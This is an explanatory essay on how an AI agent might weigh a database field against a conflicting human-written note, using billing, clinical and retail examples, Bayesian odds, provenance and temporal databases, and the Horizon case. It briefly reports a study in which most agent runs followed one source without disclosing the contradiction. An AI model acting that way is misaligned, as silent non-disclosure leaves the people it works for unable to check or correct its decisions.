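# Which source an AI should trust when a database field contradicts a human-written note

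## What it means for a field and a note to disagree

AI systems that work with an organisation's records often read two accounts of the same fact, one in a database field and one in a note written by a person, and sometimes the two disagree. Suppose a company's database has `account_status = active` for a customer, but an employee wrote in a support note dated 5 March that the customer had phoned and cancelled. The company asks an AI agent (a language model that can act through software) to send the next invoice. The agent may bill someone who has left if it relies on the database, or stop billing someone who is still a customer if it relies on the note.

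Hospitals and factories have the same problem. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who judges a patient stable while the vital signs show deterioration, and a machine whose sensor readings look normal while maintenance reports point to a coming failure. The warning is in the numbers in the first case and in the text in the second, which is some reason to doubt a general rule favouring either.

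A *field* is a value that software stores in a fixed place with a fixed type, such as a database column, a coded diagnosis or a configuration setting. A *note* is free text about the same matter, such as a clinical note, a ticket comment or a code comment. The *system of record* is the source an organisation has declared authoritative for a given kind of fact. For account status, this is usually the billing database. Staff are expected to follow the system of record, but a particular value in it can still be wrong.

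*Provenance* is the history of a value. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for describing such histories, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more briefly as metadata about where data originated. *PROV-DM* divides a history into entities, activities and the agents responsible for them. For the support note, the entity is the text, the activities are a phone call and the typing that followed, and the responsible agent is an employee. The field's value, "active", might come from a sign-up form that nobody has touched in two years or from a program that checked every account last night, and the value alone doesn't show which.

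An AI agent often gets both the field and the note through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software fetches documents or records relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Language model researchers call such disagreements knowledge conflicts. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three kinds, and recent work such as *ReCon* (2026) still uses this division. The division depends on the difference between a model's input, or context, and its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training.

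In a context-memory conflict, the input contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. For example, a model may have learned from old web pages that a shop allows 30 days for refunds, and then read the shop's current policy, which allows 14. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of the input contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the parametric knowledge is inconsistent, so the model answers the same question differently when the user rephrases it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this inconsistency mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

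A contradiction between a field and a note is nearly always an inter-context conflict, meaning a conflict between two sources in the model's context. The model's parametric knowledge doesn't provide a third account, because training didn't teach it whether a particular customer phoned on 5 March. But the model has read a great deal about how companies keep records, and this may have inclined it to trust one source over the other.

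Xu and colleagues found that context-memory conflict was the most heavily studied of the three types of conflict. Much of the work on it assumes that retrieved context is more reliable than the model's memory, a premise that Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, identify as fundamental to RAG. The premise can fail badly even when the conflict is between context and memory. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. The premise doesn't help with the cancelled account, because the field and the note are both retrieved context.

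Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, studies a narrower case of inter-context conflict, in which designers give a model two legitimate sources without ranking them. In one scenario, a stored user preference is to deploy software to an old server address, but a developer's instruction file requires a new one. A database and a ticket system are often unranked in the same way until somebody declares a system of record. The important difference is that Pandey treats neither source as correct and measures only which one a model follows, whereas the customer's case has a correct answer, because the customer either cancelled or did not.

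### Contradictions and their lookalikes

Database researchers needed a precise definition of conflict long before language models existed, because merging two customer lists means checking every row for conflicts. *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2006) defines a contradiction as two or more different non-empty values for the same property of the same object. In the paper's example, one film table dates *Snatch* to 2000 and another dates it to 1999.

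That definition applies only when both values describe the same property of the same object. In Bleiholder and Naumann's scheme, someone must first match the columns (one table has "Title", the other "Titel") and then work out which rows describe the same thing. If the support employee attached the note to the wrong J. Smith, the field and the note do not conflict, because they describe different people.

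Even with the right customer, there are four common ways for a field and a note to look contradictory while both are true.

| What differs | Field | Note | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Active, as of 1 March | Customer cancelled on 5 March | The status changed in between |
| Definition | Active, meaning paid up to the end of the month | Cancelled, meaning no renewal | The two words answer different questions |
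| Level of detail | Cancelled on 5 March | Cancelled in early March | One date is more exact |
| Missing entry | Cancellation date empty | Cancelled on 5 March | Nobody filled in the date |

Real billing systems routinely produce this mismatch in definitions. *Cancel a subscription*, a help page from the payments company Paddle, says that a customer who cancels through the company's portal keeps the status "active" until the next billing date. A sample record on the page has the status "active", a cancellation scheduled for 8 May 2024, and an empty field for the next billing date. Square's *Cancel subscription* likewise says that the status changes from ACTIVE to CANCELED only after the paid period ends. At a company that uses either system, the employee's note and the account status could both be accurate. The agent should then send no renewal invoice, but it was never told to check the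 field that shows this.

The note's wording can also be imprecise. Paddle warns that customers sometimes say they want to cancel when they only want to drop an add-on or a few users from a larger subscription. An employee who wrote "customer cancelled" after such a call reported the conversation honestly but misdescribed the subscription. Public statistics have the same problem. *Web Data Integration* (Bizer, 2019) lists population and GDP among the concepts that data providers define differently.

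Differences in detail are easier to spot, but short extracts can make them look worse than they are. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched the web for when Toyota "first came" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. An agent that reads a one-line summary of a support call instead of the whole ticket has much the same problem.

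The same researchers asked trained annotators to classify the search results for 458 questions. In 161 cases the results did not conflict, and in another 115 they gave different answers that one person could accept together. The remaining 182 involved incompatible answers, of which 115 were differences of opinion or of research findings, 62 came from outdated pages and 5 from misinformation. About three in five cases were therefore not contradictions, even though the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts. Because of that choice, these shares don't measure how common conflicts are in general.

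Outdated information is hard to classify. Cattan and colleagues count it as a real conflict, while Dong and Naumann's 2009 tutorial, *Data Fusion*, treats "out-of-date" as a third possibility between true and false. Whether an outdated status field contradicts a note depends on what the reader takes the field's value to mean. "Active as of 1 March" is compatible with a note recording a cancellation on 5 March. But the field contains only the word "active", without a date, so anyone who reads it on 20 March will take it as a statement about 20 March, which contradicts the note and is wrong. An agent can often resolve the conflict by finding out when each value was written, but this isn't always safe. Dong and Naumann point out that stale values are hard to tell from incorrect ones, and the most recent value may itself be a mistake.

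### What an empty field means

Suppose the database has a column for the cancellation date, and it is empty for this customer. The customer may still have cancelled, unless every cancellation ends up in that column.

Under what logicians call the *closed-world assumption*, anything a database does not list as true is false. An airline's passenger list for a flight is close enough to complete that a missing name means the person is not booked. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. The closed-world assumption fails for Paddle's sample record. The cancellation-date field is empty although the customer has already asked to cancel, because the system fills in the date only when the cancellation takes effect.

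The choice of assumption also determines whether the field and the note conflict. If the company knows that the column is complete, the empty entry means "not cancelled" and contradicts the note. Otherwise, the field has no value and the note is the only evidence. Bleiholder and Naumann use a separate term, uncertainty, for cases where one source has a value and the other has none. The usual remedy is to take the value that exists, which is sensible for an incomplete table but discards the evidence of the empty entry in a complete one.

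Many tables are complete for some kinds of entry and not for others. A company may be sure that its database holds every cancellation made on the website, because software writes those entries, but not every cancellation made by phone, because an employee has to remember to enter those. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys the logic of querying data under this kind of partial closed-world assumption. In the running example, an empty cancellation date would be strong evidence against a website cancellation but very little evidence against a phone cancellation, which is what the note describes.

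An omission from a note is weaker evidence still. Few people expect a support employee to write down everything that did not happen.

### The possible responses

Once an agent has ruled out the lookalikes, it has six options:

- follow the field and send the invoice;
- follow the note and hold the invoice back;
- report both values to whoever gave it the task;
- check a third source, such as the phone log;
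- ask the customer or the employee who wrote the note;
- abstain, taking no step until someone settles the matter.

An agent can combine some of these, for example by holding the invoice and reporting why. It can also follow one source without mentioning the contradiction, as happened with most of the conflicts in Pandey's tests, where 89% of runs did not disclose it.

Most of the options have counterparts in Bleiholder and Naumann's catalogue of database strategies. "Pass it on" reports both values. "No gossiping" leaves every inconsistent item out of the answer, which is a form of abstention. "Trust your friends" fixes a preferred source once and uses it for every value, and is the catalogue's closest match to a system of record. They class it as conflict *avoidance*, because a system that always takes the preferred source may never detect that the other one disagreed. Other strategies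 suit numbers better than statuses. "Meet in the middle", for example, takes an average, which is impossible for statuses such as "active" and "cancelled".

Cattan and colleagues match the response to the type of disagreement. They want a model to combine compatible sources without presenting them as opposed, prefer the more recent source when one is outdated, and summarise the positions neutrally when experts differ. This approach separates cases that a single strategy would treat alike, but it requires the model to recognise the type of disagreement first.

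Always following the same source takes less work, but Pham Van and Tran show how badly it can perform. Their system earns +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They study conflicts between retrieved context and a model's own knowledge, but the same arithmetic applies to a field and a note. If the field is right in a share *f* of conflicts, always following it earns *f* − (1 − *f*), or 2*f* − 1, on average. At *f* = 0.9, that is 0.8. In another department, where *f* is 0.3, the same rule earns −0.4, and the agent would do better never to answer. Their experiments show the same pattern. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context or choose implicitly scored between 64 and 72 (correct minus wrong answers per hundred questions) when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when it contained a wrong answer.

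Under the same scoring, a system should give the likeliest answer if its probability exceeds one half, and abstain otherwise. With only two possible values, one always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining gains nothing. Abstaining becomes worthwhile when the penalty for errors is larger. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one earns, the threshold rises to 0.9.

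### The fact and the action

Deciding what to believe about the account is separate from deciding what to do about the invoice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. The best action can therefore be one that suits the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

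The agent would have to estimate *p*, the probability that the account is active, from the origins of the two records. Suppose, as an invented example, that billing a departed customer costs the company 40 in complaints, refunds and staff time, and that delaying a valid invoice costs 5. Sending the invoice has an expected cost of 40(1 − *p*), and holding it has an expected cost of 5*p*, so sending costs less only if *p* is above 40/45, or about 0.89. An agent that puts *p* at 0.8 thinks the field is probably right but should still hold the invoice, because the expected cost is 4 for holding and 8 for sending.

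Holding an invoice does not commit the company to treating the note as correct, either. If an agent cancelled the subscription in the billing system on the same evidence, that would be a much larger step, because Paddle does not allow anyone to reinstate a cancelled subscription. A customer who had only wanted to drop an add-on would have to sign up again, whereas calling the customer to check takes a few minutes.

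## How often fields and notes are wrong, and why

An agent deciding whether to send the invoice needs to estimate the probability that the status field is right, and it can start with how often such fields are wrong. Few organisations know this. Finding out requires comparing the records with something better, such as a count of the goods on a shelf or an expert's rereading of a patient's chart, which is slow and expensive. Where researchers have done this, they have found error rates from a few per cent to well over half.

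### How fields go wrong

A field accepts only the values its designers allowed. A dentist whose patient falls between two options on a drop-down list has to pick one, and the choice looks as definite as any other entry. Chuang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?*, suggest that rigid lists lead clinicians to choose the "closest fit" over the most precise description, or to fill in boxes just to finish the form. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

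Forms can also require more detail than the person filling them in has. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, list the diagnosis dates that a research database held for ten German prostate cancer patients. Nine of the ten dates fall on the first day of a month, probably because the notes gave only a month and whoever filled in the form had to supply a day. A program may then report a false conflict between 1 August 2022 in the field and "August 2022" in the note.

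Default values cause a related problem. When the language model in the same project found no date in a note, it had to enter a preset one, apparently 1 January 1901. That date is obviously not real in a living patient's record, but a plausible default is much harder to spot. The customer's "active" status may be a default, if the billing software gives it to every new account. "Cancelled" is better evidence in this respect, because a person or a program had to set it.

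Payment also affects what staff record, because hospitals assign diagnosis codes mainly for billing. Staff have much less reason to enter a diagnosis that doesn't change the payment. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found these codes inconsistent between institutions and prone to mistakes and omissions, particularly for secondary diagnoses.

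Other errors occur after someone has made the right decision. The employee who took a customer's call may cancel the account correctly in the support system, but if the nightly program that copies changes to the billing database then fails, the billing field stays "active", with no sign that an update is missing. Someone may also type the wrong code. In ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, E10 is type 1 diabetes and E11 is type 2, so one wrong digit produces a valid code for a different disease. A misspelt word in a note, by contrast, is usually still readable.

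### How notes go wrong

Electronic records make it easy to reuse text. A doctor who sees the same patient every day can start each note from a copy of the previous one and change only what is new, a practice known as copying forward. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how templates and copy-and-paste have filled clinical notes with redundant text.

Copying text from one note to the next makes notes redundant and, more seriously, can leave them out of date. Suppose Monday's note contains "awaiting scan results", and the doctor copies this into the notes for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, although the results arrived on Tuesday evening. A reader who prefers the most recent source will trust Thursday's outdated note over the results field, which changed on Tuesday. A reader who counts sources will find four notes against one field, even though all four notes repeat a single observation.

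Notes also depend on memory. A support employee who takes six calls before writing any of them up may attach a cancellation to the wrong customer, or forget that the caller wanted it to take effect at the end of the month. Nachbar and colleagues found contradictions within notes and attributed them partly to doctors writing under time pressure. Some notes gave the diagnosis date several times or only in part, so two careful readers could extract different dates.

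Free text allows ambiguity that a field would exclude. "Customer wants to cancel, will call back" might describe a cancellation or only the intention to make one. "No history of diabetes" might be the patient's answer to a question, or template text in a note by a doctor who never asked about diabetes.

Finally, notes can go out of date because people usually don't edit them once they're written. Billing software updates a customer's status when the customer pays or leaves, but if a customer changes their mind on 9 March, staff usually don't update the note from 5 March. Any record of the change is in a separate note. Code comments go out of date in much the same way when someone edits the code but not the comment.

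### Measured error rates

The study by Chuang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of fields against notes. The researchers examined 4,542 visits in 2021 at two academic dental centres that use the same records software and the same list of diagnoses. Database queries retrieved the coded diagnosis of gum disease, and a language model trained for the task extracted the diagnosis from the written notes. Both the field and the notes contained a diagnosis for 1,941 visits.

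The field and the note gave different stages of disease in 287 of those visits, or 14.8%. The scale runs from healthy gums or gingivitis up to stage IV, and in 164 visits (8.4% of the 1,941, and more than half of the disagreements) the two entries were at least two stages apart. The field had the milder stage in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Some of these differences may come from the language model misreading the notes, although stage was among the items it extracted best.

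Two specialists then reviewed a random sample of charts to establish the correct diagnosis. The results were poor for both sources:

| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Coded diagnosis matched the specialists | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Written diagnosis matched the specialists | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| Field and note matched each other | 88% | 77% |

The notes were slightly more accurate at both centres, but the differences could be due to chance. Their advantage was clearer on a measure that gives large errors more weight than small ones. The researchers suspect that some errors came from dentists still learning a classification introduced only a few years earlier. They did not check the disagreements one by one, so their study cannot show how often the field or the note was right in those cases, and in some of them probably neither was.

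The rates in the table are also a reason not to treat agreement between the field and the note as confirmation. At the first centre, the field was wrong in 55.5% of the reviewed charts but differed from the note in only 12% of visits. If both rates applied to the same visits, the field and the note would have contained the same wrong stage in at least 43% of them. The equivalent figure for the second centre is 28%. These bounds are rough because the samples only partly overlap. Shared errors are to be expected if one dentist makes both entries, because a misjudgment of the disease will appear in both.

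Nachbar and colleagues found a much lower rate of a different kind of error. Nurses and doctors had entered up to 61 items per patient in a research database, such as tumour stage, test results and dates. An experienced medical physicist checked the entries for ten patients, and about 7.5% needed correction. The entries corrected most often were the date of diagnosis and the date of the first assessment of a patient's general fitness. In a separate group of 90 patients, the researchers checked 24 cases in which the database lacked the date of that fitness assessment, and found it in the notes in 23 of them.

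Ten patients is a small sample. The check also mostly tested whether data had been copied correctly, so if a doctor wrote the wrong date in a note and a nurse copied it exactly, the entry would probably have passed.

Outside medicine, checking a record can be as simple as counting stock. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. According to Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pay Suppliers Late*, a record counted as inaccurate if its quantity did not match the quantity in the shop, so an error of one unit was enough.

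Software keeps a stock record by adding each delivery and subtracting each sale, so any theft, breakage or wrongly scanned item leaves the total wrong until someone next counts the shelf. This explains why DeHoratius and Raman found fewer errors where shops audited their stock well. They also found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in inaccuracy, and differences between shops for only 2.7%, so the kind of product mattered much more than the shop. Programs that reorder goods usually use the number without checking it. Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record* discusses this weakness in connection with a newer study of about 24,000 products in 11 British grocery shops.

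### Facts that only one source contains

Often only one of the two sources covers a given subject. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, measured the overlap in Dutch general practice records for 1.8 million patients. Software picked out medical terms in the notes and looked for codes with a similar meaning in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the terms had a matching code, and 42% of the codes had a matching term in the notes. These figures measure overlap in subject matter, so a matched term and code could still give conflicting values.

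The gap is wider for social circumstances. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (2025), Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues had annotators read notes on 1,646 patients at Nantes University Hospital, looking for facts such as living conditions, work and smoking. The annotators found at least one such fact in the notes of 1,621 patients (98.5%), while the coded records contained one for only 46 (2.8%). These are omissions, not contradictions, because Nantes evidently did not code such facts for every patient.

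The 98.5% figure overstates how much notes contain in general, because the researchers sampled only notes with a social history section, which fewer than one in six of the eligible reports had. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because ICD-10 covers only some of these facts and focuses on problems, whereas a note that mentioned two daughters counted as recording a social factor. Even so, 2.8% is very low. In a few cases the codes contained something the notes lacked, usually that the patient lived alone.

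### The Horizon case

For years, the British Post Office believed its computer records over the accounts of people who ran its branches. Its accounting software, Horizon, used recorded transactions to calculate how much money a branch should have, and displayed a shortfall if the branch had less. Many sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, insisted that they had taken nothing. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as evidence of crime and prosecuted. But the software had faults, and Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports more than 900 wrongful convictions.

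A retailer that counts a shelf and finds fewer items than the computer predicted normally corrects the record, even though theft is a possible cause. The Post Office had the same kind of mismatch, between a calculated total and a physical count, but it pursued the sub-postmaster. A court hearing one such case had only one sub-postmaster's word against the accounts. Hundreds of similar complaints would have been strong evidence of a software fault, but only someone looking across many branches could have seen them together.

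English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, to which SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position. Courts have also applied the presumption in civil cases, according to Computer Weekly.

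A defendant can rebut the presumption, but whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence needed to do so. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how the victim of a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system behind the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

The presumption also covers only whether the machine worked properly. A computer can correctly store a figure that somebody mistyped. In criminal cases, if a computer's output depends on information from a person, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party using the output to prove that the information was accurate.

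In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti tried to abolish the presumption with an amendment that would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, and the presumption remained in force. According to the transcript at Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

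The main objection to abolition is practical, since computer records appear in so many cases. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Lord Arbuthnot had already answered this objection. He quoted the minister's own letter, which described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in those countries.

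In May, the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the changes as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which would leave the presumption in place. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* record the signing of a set of amended rules but no discussion of computer evidence.

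Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was still contesting appeals over Capture, the branch software that preceded Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the court service's systems that caused evidence to disappear, or to look as if it had.

### Which facts each source records better

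Notes are usually a better source than fields for a person's circumstances and the reasons behind a decision. The Nantes and Dutch figures both suggest this. Seinen and colleagues found a median of 15 medical terms in the notes of a visit for depression, compared with one coded item. For a diabetes visit, which involves routine measurements and prescriptions, the medians were 12 and six. Notes also tend to be more up to date than codes during a hospital stay because staff often assign billing codes only later, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out.

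Fields do better than notes for events that software records as they happen and that few people would write down, such as a payment or a laboratory result. The Dutch patients' full records contained about three times as many coded items as their visits alone. Fields also work well for basic details collected on every form. Bazoge and colleagues cite a US study of more than five million patients in which address and race were well documented in structured data, but fewer than 5% of records mentioned housing, income or social isolation.

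All of this evidence concerns where a fact is likely to appear, which is easier to measure than whether the fact is true. For stock, a physical count shows whether the record is correct. For gum disease, the reference was the judgment of two specialists who worked from charts and had not examined the patients for the study. For the social factors in Nantes, there was no reference, since the researchers compared notes with codes and did not ask patients whether either was correct.

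The agent needs to know how often the field is right *when the note disagrees with it*, and even an accurate overall error rate does not provide this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a status field is wrong for 2% of customers and notes about status are wrong for 10%, that the errors are independent, and that only two statuses exist. The field is right and the note wrong in 9.8% of cases (0.98 × 0.10), and the reverse is true in 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). The field is therefore wrong in 1.8 of every 11.6 disagreements, or about 16%, which is about eight times its overall error rate. The calculation changes if the errors are not independent, for example because text was copied between the two sources or both contain the same mistake. A company could measure the rate directly by telephoning a random sample of the customers whose field and note disagree.

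## Weighing conflicting records by their origin

A company that hasn't surveyed its customers by telephone can still use what it knows about each source separately, such as how often the field stays "active" after a cancellation and how often employees write cancellation notes by mistake. Bayes' rule turns these rates into a probability that the customer has cancelled.

### Combining the two records

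The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The calculation starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at either record, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each record. This ratio is the probability of finding the record if the customer has cancelled, divided by the probability of finding it if the customer has not:

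posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the field × ratio for the note

The rates in this example are invented. When the invoice falls due, 5% of customers have cancelled. The field still shows "active" for 30% of them and for 99% of the customers who haven't cancelled. A cancellation note exists for 60% of the customers who have cancelled and for 1% of the others, perhaps because an employee attached it to the wrong account.

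| | If the customer has cancelled | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading either record | 5% | 95% | 0.053 |
| Field shows "active" | 30% | 99% | 0.303 |
| Cancellation note exists | 60% | 1% | 60 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 0.957, or a probability of about 49%. Counting customers gives the same answer. Of 200,000 customers, 10,000 have cancelled, 3,000 of those still show as active, and 1,800 of those 3,000 also have a note. Among the 190,000 who have not cancelled, 188,100 show as active, and 1,881 of those have a mistaken note. So 3,681 customers have this pair of records, and 1,800 of them have cancelled.

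The note is much stronger evidence than the field. Alone, the note would raise the probability of cancellation from 5% to 76%, and the field would lower it to 1.6%. The combined result is close to even because few customers cancel. At a company where 20% of customers have cancelled, the same two records would give 82%. Pham Van and Tran, whose own system takes such a prior as a setting, point out that for language models the prior depends on the deployment and cannot be determined from any single input.

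Now suppose the company refreshed the field from a list of cancellations after the employee wrote the note, and that only 2% of cancelled accounts still show "active" after a refresh. The ratio for the field falls from 0.303 to 0.020, and the probability of cancellation falls from 49% to about 6%. The field and the note contain the same words in both versions, so an agent that sees only the words can't tell which version it is in.

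### When the records are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two records are independent once the customer's true status is fixed. Among customers who have cancelled, for instance, those with a note must be no more likely than the rest to show as active. This may well be false, because notes mostly come from phone calls, and phone cancellations are the ones that employees forget to enter in the database. If the field stays "active" for 45% of cancelled customers who have a note, instead of 30%, the probability of cancellation rises from 49% to 59%.

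Copying causes a much larger error. Suppose software copies every support note into the sales team's system, and the agent finds the cancellation in both places. If it treats the copy as a second independent note, it multiplies the odds by 60 again, and the probability rises from 49% to about 98%. But the probability should stay at 49%, because the copy exists whenever the original does, whether or not the customer has cancelled, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same mistake can happen with hospital notes that are copied forward.

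The size of a disagreement doesn't help an agent choose between records either, although some software uses it. AdaCAD, a method for generating text, measures how far the retrieved context shifts a language model's predictions and gives the context more weight when the shift is larger. Pham Van and Tran prove that such a measure cannot improve the choice between two sources if it tends to take the same values whichever source is right. They tested AdaCAD with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When the context was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if that was wrong too. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, a wrong context led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it. Even a complete contradiction, such as "active" and "cancelled", shows the agent only that at least one record is wrong or out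 of date.

### Tracing a value back through the database

An AI needs a record of provenance to know whether the field came from a refresh, or whether one note is a copy of another. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a value produced by a database query. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced the result's existence, and *where-provenance* is the place from which the query extracted the value.

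*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) illustrates where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for agencies that offer boat trips returns BayTours and its phone number. The where-provenance of the number is a single cell, in the agency's row of the first table. The why-provenance consists of two sets of rows, each sufficient to put BayTours in the result. Both sets contain the agency's row, which one pairs with its Santa Cruz boat trip and the other with its Monterey boat trip. If the Santa Cruz trip is a data-entry error, BayTours still belongs in the list because of the Monterey trip, but if the agency's row is an error, neither set supports the result.

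For the disputed account, where-provenance might lead to a cell in the sign-up system that a program copied the word "active" from. Why-provenance might lead to a payment that caused another program to classify the account as active. A payment in March would be some evidence that the customer was still there in March, but a sign-up form from two years ago would be weak evidence of that.

Where-provenance also depends on how a programmer wrote the query. In the travel example, the agency's name appears in both tables. Two queries that always return identical results can take the name from different tables, and so give it different where-provenance. An agent shouldn't conclude from this that the results have separate origins in any useful sense.

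A list of contributing rows doesn't show how a result depends on them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents this dependence algebraically by giving each input row a letter, multiplying letters when a query uses rows together, and adding terms when there are alternative ways to reach the same result. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, except that subtraction need not be possible.

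In their example, a query on a small table produces two results with these expressions:

- first result: 2*r*² + *rs*
- second result: 2*s*² + *rs*

Rows *r* and *s* contribute to both results, so a list of contributing rows would be the same for each. The expressions show that the query reaches each result in three ways. All three use *r* for the first result, but two of the three use only *s* for the second. If *r* is wrong, setting it to zero removes the first result and leaves the second with 2*s*².

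The same expressions work for other calculations. If the table contains five copies of row *r* and one of row *s*, the first expression comes to 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55, so the first result appears 55 times. The method's main attraction is that software can compute the expression once and then substitute counts, true-or-false values or other labels.

The algebra also reveals the copying error. Suppose a dashboard shows a customer as active if either the billing system's row *b* or the support system's row *s* has that status. The expression *b* + *s* looks like two separate grounds for the result. If the support system copies its statuses from billing every night, tracing *s* back one step gives *b* + *b*, or 2*b*. There are still two ways to reach the result, but one mistake in *b* would invalidate both.

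### Histories that include people

The history of a support note includes a phone call and some typing as well as queries. The W3C standard covers these with its entities, activities and agents, and the relations between them. *Attribution* links a text to whoever is responsible for it. *Delegation* records that someone acted on another's behalf, as when a call-centre worker writes notes for the company that hired the centre. *Derivation* means that one item affected the content of another. A *revision* is a type of derivation in which the result is a new version of an earlier text.

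Derivation matters most for deciding whether two records are independent. Suppose the employee had the billing record open while writing the note. The note is separate evidence if the employee typed what the caller said, but it repeats the field if the employee glanced at the screen and wrote "account active, no action needed". Both notes come from an activity that used the billing record, but under the standard, use alone does not establish derivation. For example, a painting does not derive from paint that the artist mixed but never applied. Under the standard, whoever writes the history decides what counts as derivation.

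Weighing records by their origin also requires that someone kept their history. Cheney and colleagues describe two approaches. Software can store provenance while it processes the data, which takes extra time and space, or work it out later from the original data, which may no longer exist. Buneman, Khanna and Tan note in the slides for their talk *Data Provenance* (2001) that copying and converting databases usually destroys provenance. An agent reading an old billing database may therefore find the word "active" with no record of how it got there.

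Even a complete history doesn't contain the rates that Bayes' rule needs. It might show that a particular program wrote "active" at 2 a.m. on 12 March, but not how often that program leaves cancelled accounts marked as active. The company can find that out only by checking some of the program's results against something more reliable.

### When a fact held and when someone stored it

A date in a record can mean two things. Snodgrass, in *Temporal Databases*, distinguishes *valid time*, when a fact was true in the world, from *transaction time*, when the database contained it. If a customer cancels on 5 March and an employee enters this on 7 March, the cancellation's valid time begins on 5 March and its transaction time on 7 March. The database was therefore wrong on 6 March, even though nobody had entered anything incorrectly.

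The two times can differ in either direction. An employee may enter a cancellation today that takes effect next month, or correct an entry about last year. But Jensen and Snodgrass point out in *Temporal Specialization and Generalization* that the two are related in many practical applications. For example, a shop till stores each sale as it happens, so one date serves for both.

Most databases keep only the current state. A *bitemporal* database records both when a fact was true and when it was entered, and it never deletes an entry, so staff can find out what the company believed on 6 March about the customer's status on 5 March. This helps settle complaints. If the company billed the customer on 6 March, the bitemporal database would show that the cancellation had not yet been entered, whereas an ordinary database would show an invoice sent to someone whose account is marked as cancelled.

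An agent can go wrong by comparing dates without knowing what each one records. Suppose the employee writes the cancellation note on 6 March, and on 12 March the company moves all its accounts to a new system. The migration program copies "active" into a new field and stamps it 12 March. The field now looks newer than the note, although the information in it may be months old. The 6% figure in the earlier calculation depended on the refresh using a list of cancellations. The migration used no such list, so the field still shows "active" for 30% of cancelled customers, and the probability of cancellation is still 49%.

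The agent needs the date on which a person or program last checked the status. A provenance record can provide this date if it includes the check as an activity, but valid time and transaction time do not.

### Estimating reliability from the disagreements

Some database researchers have tried to work out which sources are reliable without checking any of their values, a problem called *truth discovery*. Finding the true values requires knowing which sources to trust, and vice versa, so the usual solution is to guess one, use it to estimate the other, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

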